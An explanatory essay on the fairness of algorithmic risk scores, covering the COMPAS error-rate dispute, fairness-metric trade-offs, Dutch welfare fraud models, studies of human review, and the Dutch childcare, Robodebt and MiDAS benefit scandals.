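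*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that arise when a lender processes a mortgage application, using artificial files that covered many unusual cases. The answers were scored by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 100 per cent only if there are no false positives or false negatives. The best model reached 80.8 per cent, or 83.6 per cent with a method the researchers devised for adjusting the models' confidence. The models also tended to treat applicants with non-English names as foreign. A lender that relied on such an answer could base its decision on a wrong fact about the applicant even if the credit file was correct.

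### The lenders' reply

Lenders argue that scores have widened access to credit and replaced the judgement of biased loan officers. In a 2013 article, the economists Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin estimated that adopting automated scoring raised a large American car-loan company's profits by about $1,000 per loan. The company could offer larger loans to low-risk customers and screen out high-risk ones, so access improved for some people and worsened for others. Fuster and colleagues predicted an increase in approvals for every group, which also supports the lenders, but their prediction comes from a simulation.

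There is good evidence that loan officers treated applicants unequally. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied mortgage applications from 1990 and found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances and credit records. Automation seems to have helped in at least one setting. Sabrina Howell and colleagues reported in 2024 that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their handling of emergency loans during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the lenders bore no credit risk on those loans, so the study shows the effect of removing people from the process rather than of predicting default.

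In a 2025 article, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo compared human decisions on recent mortgage applications with the recommendations of automated systems that do not use race. They found that measured risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Unequal treatment by loan officers therefore seems to matter much less than in 1990, although the two studies used different data and much else in mortgage lending has changed.

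A study that controls for risk factors, including the credit score, will find no unequal treatment if a bank refuses two applicants with the same low score. But Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the score is more likely to be wrong for the applicant with the thinner file.

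## Comparing errors between groups and trying to reduce the difference

Whether a score treats two groups equally depends on which errors one counts. The best-known argument about this began in May 2016, when reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica said that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS is the score that the judge had cited in sentencing Eric Loomis. The company that makes it used the same data to deny the bias.

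### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compares two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

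Two cases prove little, so the reporters also checked the scores of 7,214 defendants against arrest records for the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts and treats defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
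| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48 per cent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

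Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (the company was then called Northpointe) objects that these statistics ignore the groups' different base rates. The company preferred to compare how likely flagged defendants in each group were to be arrested again, because a judge reading a score does not know who will reoffend. That likelihood was about the same in both groups, at 63 and 59 per cent.

Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, which gives 45 per cent. Dividing the same 805 by all 2,174 flagged Black defendants gives 37 per cent, slightly less than the 41 per cent for white defendants.

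ProPublica mistakenly required two years of follow-up only for defendants with no new arrest, and not for those whom police rearrested, so reoffenders were over-represented in its data. Matias Barenstein calculated in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. However, at the lower base rate, precision for all defendants would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent.

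### Why the measures conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the measures in this dispute depend on one another. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − precision) / precision. Multiplying it by the number of correct flags, which is the number of real cases times sensitivity, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of innocent people gives

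false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

where p is the base rate. Suppose a score has a precision and a sensitivity of 60 per cent in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 700 |
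| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

This difference can arise without anyone intending it. The system could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent at the same precision only by catching 26 per cent of that group's real cases instead of 60 per cent.

The formula also separates the causes of the gap in Broward County. The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and sensitivity was 1.38 times as high. Precision was slightly better for Black defendants, which contributed a factor of 0.85. Multiplying the three factors gives a false positive rate 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gap.

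Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They asked whether a score could be calibrated within each group while also giving innocent people the same average score in both groups, and real cases the same average score in both groups. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of real cases. In a calibrated group, everyone's scores add up to the number of real cases, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. This can be rearranged as

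x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1 at a base rate of 50 per cent and about 0.43 at 30 per cent, so the same x and y cannot produce both numbers. The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, in which every innocent person scores 0 and every real case scores 100 per cent. The researchers also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions.

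Two groups with the same base rate can have equal error rates, but this is not guaranteed. Pollanen's two groups had the same base rate, yet their false positive rates were 1.1 and 14.8 per cent because police watched one group more closely.

These results also do not determine the size of the gap. A more accurate score can shrink several gaps at once, although it cannot close them all. If precision and sensitivity in the example rose from 60 to 90 per cent, the two groups' false positive rates would be 10 and 4 per cent. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore goes too far in claiming that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

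### Which errors should be equal

The argument for equal false positive rates is that people who would not be arrested again should be equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group. Among defendants in Broward County who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. The base rate explains this gap by what other Black defendants did, an explanation Britz considered unjust. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that precision mainly concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas error rates bear more directly on how the state should treat people.

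Equal precision is useful in practice because it lets a judge give a flag the same weight for every group. If flags were right 70 per cent of the time for one group and 40 per cent for another, a judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for the second. Hinsch's test of equal predictive value rests on a similar concern.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object that false positive rates can differ even when a system treats people with the same risk alike. In this invented example, the score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, and the threshold is 50 per cent.

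| Risk score | Group A | Innocent people in A | Group B | Innocent people in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 750 | 600 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 710 |

The system wrongly flags 260 of the 500 innocent people in group A, or 52 per cent, and 110 of the 710 in group B, or 15 per cent. The rates differ because more of group A's members score 50 per cent or above.

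A group's false positive rate can fall when the group is treated worse. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, each with a risk of 20 per cent. The system flags none of them, and they raise the number of innocent people in the group by 400. Group A's false positive rate falls from 52 to 29 per cent, although nobody in the original group is better off.

In 2017, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three other researchers estimated the effect of equalising false positive rates between groups in Broward County if courts detained 30 per cent of defendants. Released defendants would commit about 7 per cent more violent crime than under a rule designed only for public safety, and 14 per cent of the people detained would be defendants whom that rule would release.

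Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the base rates are mismeasured because they count arrests instead of crimes. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, a score calibrated to arrests will exaggerate Black defendants' relative risk of offending.

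This reply weakens Equivant's defence, because the 63 and 59 per cent also come from arrest records. But it also makes ProPublica's comparison less certain, because some of the people ProPublica counted as innocent had probably committed crimes without being caught.

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, suggest comparing a different quantity, the error in each person's estimated risk:

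estimation error = estimated risk − true risk

One proposed standard requires the average error to be the same for each protected group, after accounting for legitimate characteristics. Under this standard, the lender that gave frequently moving military families a risk of 8.4 per cent when their true rate was 3 per cent would be at fault. A lender that correctly gave two age groups different risks might not be, and forcing their scores to be equal could harm the group the rule was meant to protect. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe a person's true risk. A builder can estimate it from outcomes, but biased arrest records would bias the estimate.

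### Four ways to reduce a gap

The simplest repair is to leave a feature such as race out of the model, but this did not prevent the gap between groups in COMPAS scores in Broward County. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that COMPAS does not use ethnic origin or skin colour. Amnesty International expects that removing proxies for ethnicity would not prevent such gaps either, because so many details correlate with it.

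Ignoring a characteristic can also make a score less fair. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women with a high COMPAS rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. The company offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Dropping a feature works better when the feature predicts what gets recorded rather than what people do. Suppose two defendants have the same number of arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Her arrests probably represent fewer crimes, because police there catch more offences. A model trained on arrests will still raise her score, since police are more likely to arrest her again. Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Goel argued in 2024 that leaving out the neighbourhood in such a case makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

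*Reweighting* leaves the features alone and changes how much each past example counts in training. Each example gets the weight

weight = share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome / share of people with both

Suppose a city has investigated 500 people with Western nationalities and 500 with non-Western ones, and has recorded faults in 200 of the Western group's applications and 300 of the non-Western group's. A faulty application from a non-Western applicant gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 0.83, and a correct one gets 1.25. For Western applicants, a faulty application gets 1.25 and a correct one 0.83. After weighting, both groups have the same rate of faults, so the model is less likely to treat nationality, or anything correlated with it, as a warning sign. The method assumes that the model should ignore the whole difference in the records. If some of the difference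 is real, the model loses that information too.

*Separate thresholds* change only the final decision. In the example with groups A and B, raising group A's threshold to 80 per cent would reduce its false positive rate from 52 to 12 per cent. The system would then miss 260 of the group's 500 real cases instead of 60. It would also not flag 400 people in group A with a 50 per cent risk, while flagging 200 people in group B with the same risk. To make the false positive rates equal, the operator would have to flag about 35 of those 400 people at random. Separate thresholds also require the operator to know each person's group and use it in the decision, which the law may forbid.

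The last method is to look for another model that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap. Emily Black and her co-authors, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, argue that such a *less discriminatory algorithm* nearly always exists, because many models can predict the same outcome about equally well. They want companies to have a duty to search for one.

Suppose a lender trains 200 models with different features and settings, and 40 of them are within half a percentage point of the best model's accuracy. In one of these 40, the share of applicants refused who would have repaid differs between two groups by nine percentage points, and in another by four. Choosing the second model lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point from the best. But the smallest gap among the 40 is probably small partly by luck, so the lender should measure it again on new applicants. If the groups repay at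 different rates, a gap will remain in at least one measure however many models the lender trains.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy in criminal justice is largely an illusion, because the accuracy lost is accuracy in predicting arrests. They used 60,789 COMPAS scores from Broward County and estimated that Black people received scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables in their appendix, which include age, marital status and custody status, omit earlier arrests. Longer criminal records may therefore explain some of the difference.

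The researchers then trained a standard regression on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. They conclude that an ordinary model can enlarge a racial difference as well as copy it.

To reduce the difference, they searched for models that flagged equal shares of Black people and others, and in a separate run for models with similar error rates in both groups. They compared the results with two years of arrest records. The table counts as wrongly flagged the people with no new arrest, and as missed the people whom police rearrested. (The article's own tables use "positive" for a low-risk rating, so they list the wrongly flagged as false negatives.)

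| | Black people wrongly flagged, of 359 | Black people missed, of 262 | Others wrongly flagged, of 444 | Others missed, of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, first run | 63 | 107 | 27 | 124 |
| Model with equal shares flagged | 2 | 250 | 1 | 171 |
| Standard model, second run | 96 | 62 | 45 | 89 |
| Model with closer error rates | 27 | 133 | 12 | 128 |

The model with equal shares achieved equality by flagging very few people, 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 59 per cent for Black people and from 76 to 72 per cent for the others.

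The researchers answer that predicting arrests less accurately need not mean predicting crime less accurately. This is true if the correction is about as large as the bias in the arrest records, and they accept that the correction could be too large. Here it almost certainly was, because the model missed 250 of the 262 Black people whom police rearrested, and a bias that doubled the number of arrests could not account for that many. The model also missed 47 more people in the other group, where the argument about inflated Black arrest rates does not apply.

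The model with closer error rates is better evidence for their view. It wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of Black people with no new arrest, down from 27 per cent, and 2.7 per cent of others, down from 10 per cent. Accuracy fell by a percentage point or less in each group. But the model flagged only about half as many people, as a higher threshold would also do. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who were arrested again. Accuracy barely changed only because it counts both mistakes equally. Whether the model is an improvement depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

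The researchers report a similar result for credit from a 2023 study. Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou trained a model on American mortgage decisions from 2019, then adjusted it to make approval rates more equal. The gap between Black applicants and others fell from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for everyone else, while accuracy fell by about three points. Because the model was trained on lenders' approvals rather than on repayments, the study cannot show how many of the additional borrowers would have defaulted.

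### Rotterdam's fraud score

Independent audits of systems in public use are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited five years of decisions at a public employment agency. Two of the most detailed audits concern welfare in the Netherlands, where journalists at the non-profit Lighthouse Reports obtained the models used by two cities.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language and caseworkers' comments on appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some had to show bank statements, and others had their homes searched by investigators, who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

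Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, compared risk scores between groups in two ways. They compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. They also made two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, for instance with everybody listed as a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies must come from that characteristic.

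Changing only the recorded sex made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the highest-scoring tenth. Changing the variables for Dutch proficiency made people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as likely to be in that tenth as people with good Dutch. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the top tenth as in the data as a whole, but changing parenthood alone produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference for parents came from other characteristics associated with having children. A copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother had more than five times as many flags as a copy in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

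These tests measure who gets flagged, but not whether the flags are correct. Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes of its investigations, so the journalists could not calculate false positive rates or precision for any group. If parents did break the rules more often, that would explain some of the difference in how often they were flagged.

There was other evidence that the model was poor. The city's evaluation found it only 50 per cent better than random selection. Investigations of randomly chosen recipients had found some rule-breaking in about 21 per cent of cases, so if "better" refers to precision, about two in three flags were wrong. Age influenced the score more than anything else, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

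Rotterdam's programmers wrote a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. Officials say later internal checks found bias they could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. They suspended the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a similar system in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications need investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace and asked outside experts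 to review the project.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed it anyway. They considered the system disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
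| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher false positive rate had the more reliable flags. Amsterdam decided to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, to spread needless investigations evenly. Innocent applicants in one group can still be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. By these figures, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

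The city then ran the model on about a year of applications, and investigators rechecked the results without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

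Reweighting the training data by nationality almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting one difference could leave others hidden, for example among migrant women.

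In the summer of 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding faulty applications. The city had expected to save €2.4 million a year. It ended the pilot in November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

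The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training examples deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have corrected this.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a difference of 22 per cent or more in either direction would occur about one time in 13 even with an unbiased model. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, which might have settled the question, but the city could not rule out discriminating against real applicants in the meantime.

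*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, describes a more general problem with numerical targets. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues in it that a model can satisfy a requirement such as equal selection in countless ways, many of which don't serve the requirement's purpose. An extreme case is the Broward County model that equalised the shares flagged by flagging almost nobody. Weerts still thinks a careful agency could use such systems in some cases, though the cost may make it more sensible to prevent fraud instead.

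Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

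## Human review and the correction of mistakes

Amsterdam gave the whole decision back to its caseworkers. More often, an agency keeps using its risk score and has a person check each flag before acting on it. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

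The number of innocent people such a check clears depends on the reviewer. In the table of 1,000 people, the system flagged 40 real cases and 95 innocent people. A careful reviewer might clear 76 of the innocent people and mistakenly clear four real cases, leaving 36 real cases and 19 innocent people to face a penalty. A reviewer who usually trusts the system might clear only 19 innocent people and one real case, leaving 39 real cases and 76 innocent people. Precision rises from 30 to 65 per cent with the careful reviewer, but only to 34 per cent with the trusting one.

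### Trusting the score too much, or selectively

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. Psychologists have documented it mainly in aviation and medicine. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to ignore a computer's good advice, often after seeing the computer make a mistake. A reviewer can also trust the computer selectively, accepting a flag that fits a stereotype and questioning one that does not.

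Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for these tendencies in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked 605 Dutch adults to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written assessment and a score from 1 to 10, and the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment. Half the participants believed the scores came from an algorithm, and half believed they came from consultants. Only 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent the consultants', so there was no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm. However, they were all shown the contrary evidence, which a busy official may never look for.

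In a second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. They followed the low score 12.3 per cent of the time against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 per cent against the Dutch teacher. This result is fragile because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent.

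The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. These participants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one. Many mentioned the scandal in their answers. Publicity may therefore make officials more careful, but it is not known how long this effect lasts.

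In other experiments, too, people distrusted advice more than they deferred to it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

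A judge who distrusts risk scores can overrule a low one and jail a harmless defendant, so distrust does not necessarily protect innocent people. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consult a risk score before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. Megan Stevenson's study of the change, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise it, found that releases rose at first but fell back almost to the old level within a few years. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

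Review can reduce the number of false positives and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose 70 of the 95 innocent people flagged in the table belong to one ethnic group and 25 to another equally large one. If the reviewer clears 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, 42 people in the first and 5 in the second remain flagged. The total has roughly halved, but innocent members of the first group are now more than eight times as likely to face a penalty as those in the second, up from nearly three times.

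### Whether reviewers correct a biased system

Researchers at the European Commission tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

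Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that professionals followed a fair model and a discriminatory model equally often. They were sceptical of both and followed neither closely, although doing so would have earned most of them more money. Working alone, they had favoured women. The fair model removed this preference but not their bias by nationality. The discriminatory model led them to favour men and to choose fewer Italians.

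*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a recruiting study, found a better result when it measured the gender fairness of shortlists on a scale where higher is fairer. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and recruiters who chose from them raised the score to 0.791. Recruiters can therefore correct a biased list, but an employer would have to measure its own shortlists to know whether its recruiters do.

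### Child-welfare workers and their scores

Some of the most detailed evidence about human reviewers comes from American child-protection offices. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send an investigator. In several counties, they can consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A false positive here is a family investigated although the child is safe.

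Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers record these discussions soon after it introduced such a tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only randomly chosen teams could see the score. These teams discussed the family's history and the new report for about ten minutes on average before looking up the score.

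Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". If a score matched their view, they accepted it without question. If it didn't, they usually argued that it must be wrong because it gave too much weight to old events or to a factor such as drinking, or because it left out context. One team took no action on a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the office had already investigated them. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed. In both, the team had planned not to open an investigation but then intervened.

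Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool did not use the new report. Others were mistaken, because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score and the tool did not use those either. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it cannot show how often the caseworkers were right to disagree.

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made the county's child welfare tool read some records as zero. Staff therefore saw wrong scores for some children, though most of these scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, which they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the family's records and the details of the call.

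*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in another Colorado county. Teams could see the score for some families and not for others, and could always overrule it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The effect on a broader index of harm was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams with access to the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm, but this result is tentative because Black children made up only about 4 per cent of the sample.

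Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score mechanically would have worked less well than the teams' decisions did. The teams did not treat the score as an order, and their notes suggest it drew their attention to changes in a family's situation. The timing may also have helped, because these teams saw the score before they finished deliberating, whereas those in Douglas County had already formed a view when they saw it.

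*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial covering 4,752 child-welfare referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial found that showing supervisors the risk score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. It found no evidence that showing the score widened racial gaps.

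### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They cannot reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and they add biases of their own. The policies therefore legitimise faulty tools. An agency can adopt a score that it could not defend as an automatic decision by pointing to the official who signs off each case, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

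Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

Some reviewers do filter out errors. Staff at Germany's passenger information unit reject more than half of the automatic matches, and the child-welfare teams used scores sensibly. But these reviewers could check the computer's output against other information, such as a passport or a new report from a teacher. A judge who sees only a defendant's record and a score computed from that record has much less to check the score against. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* argues that heavy workloads and condensed information can also turn review into routine approval. Its simulation used language models as the reviewers, so it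 is only weak evidence about people.

Grimon and Mills's trial is a successful example of the testing that Green demands, so it is consistent with his argument, though it contradicts the stronger view that human oversight never works. Three benefit scandals show what can happen when governments penalise people without such tests.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government reimburses part of working parents' childcare costs. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to select applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the flagged applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International they could not see why an application had a high score, so they had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with it.

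Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that the Dutch data protection authority ruled both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory. Families of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin were among the main targets. A separate anti-fraud team also over-generalised, without using any software, by investigating whole childminding agencies and treating their customers as suspects.

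A small fault could then cost a family its whole childcare allowance, because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. Suppose, for example, that a year of childcare costs €15,000 and the state pays 80 per cent, or €12,000. The parents must pay the remaining €3,000 but can prove they paid only €2,900. A proportionate correction would give them 80 per cent of the proven €14,900 and reclaim €80. Under its reading of the law, the tax authority would reclaim the full €12,000. It also refused many parents an ordinary repayment plan, saying they had acted with intent or gross negligence.

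Correction failed at almost every later stage. Officials often did not tell parents which document was missing. Objections took months or years to resolve, and the authority collected the debt in the meantime. It also withheld relevant papers from parents and courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so even parents who reached a judge usually lost. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation, but the authority did not change course for another two years.

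The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it. It shared entries with other public bodies, and took the list offline in 2020.

A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families went bankrupt or broke up.

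### Averaged incomes: Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme used income averaging rather than a risk score. From 2016, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not seem to match, it divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which puts A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and calculates that she owes money. Her reports and the annual figure are both correct, but the system is wrong to use a yearly average as her income for particular fortnights.

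Before the scheme, officials had often asked employers for the details. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier. If they did not, the government treated the average as fact. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far too many for staff to examine each one.

Some people had their debts overturned. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method and did not appeal, so each ruling helped only one person. An appeal could have led to a public precedent. The government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million,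 though some of the people refunded may have been overpaid.

In 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It spread the wages that employers had reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. The system sent people it flagged a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and the system treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

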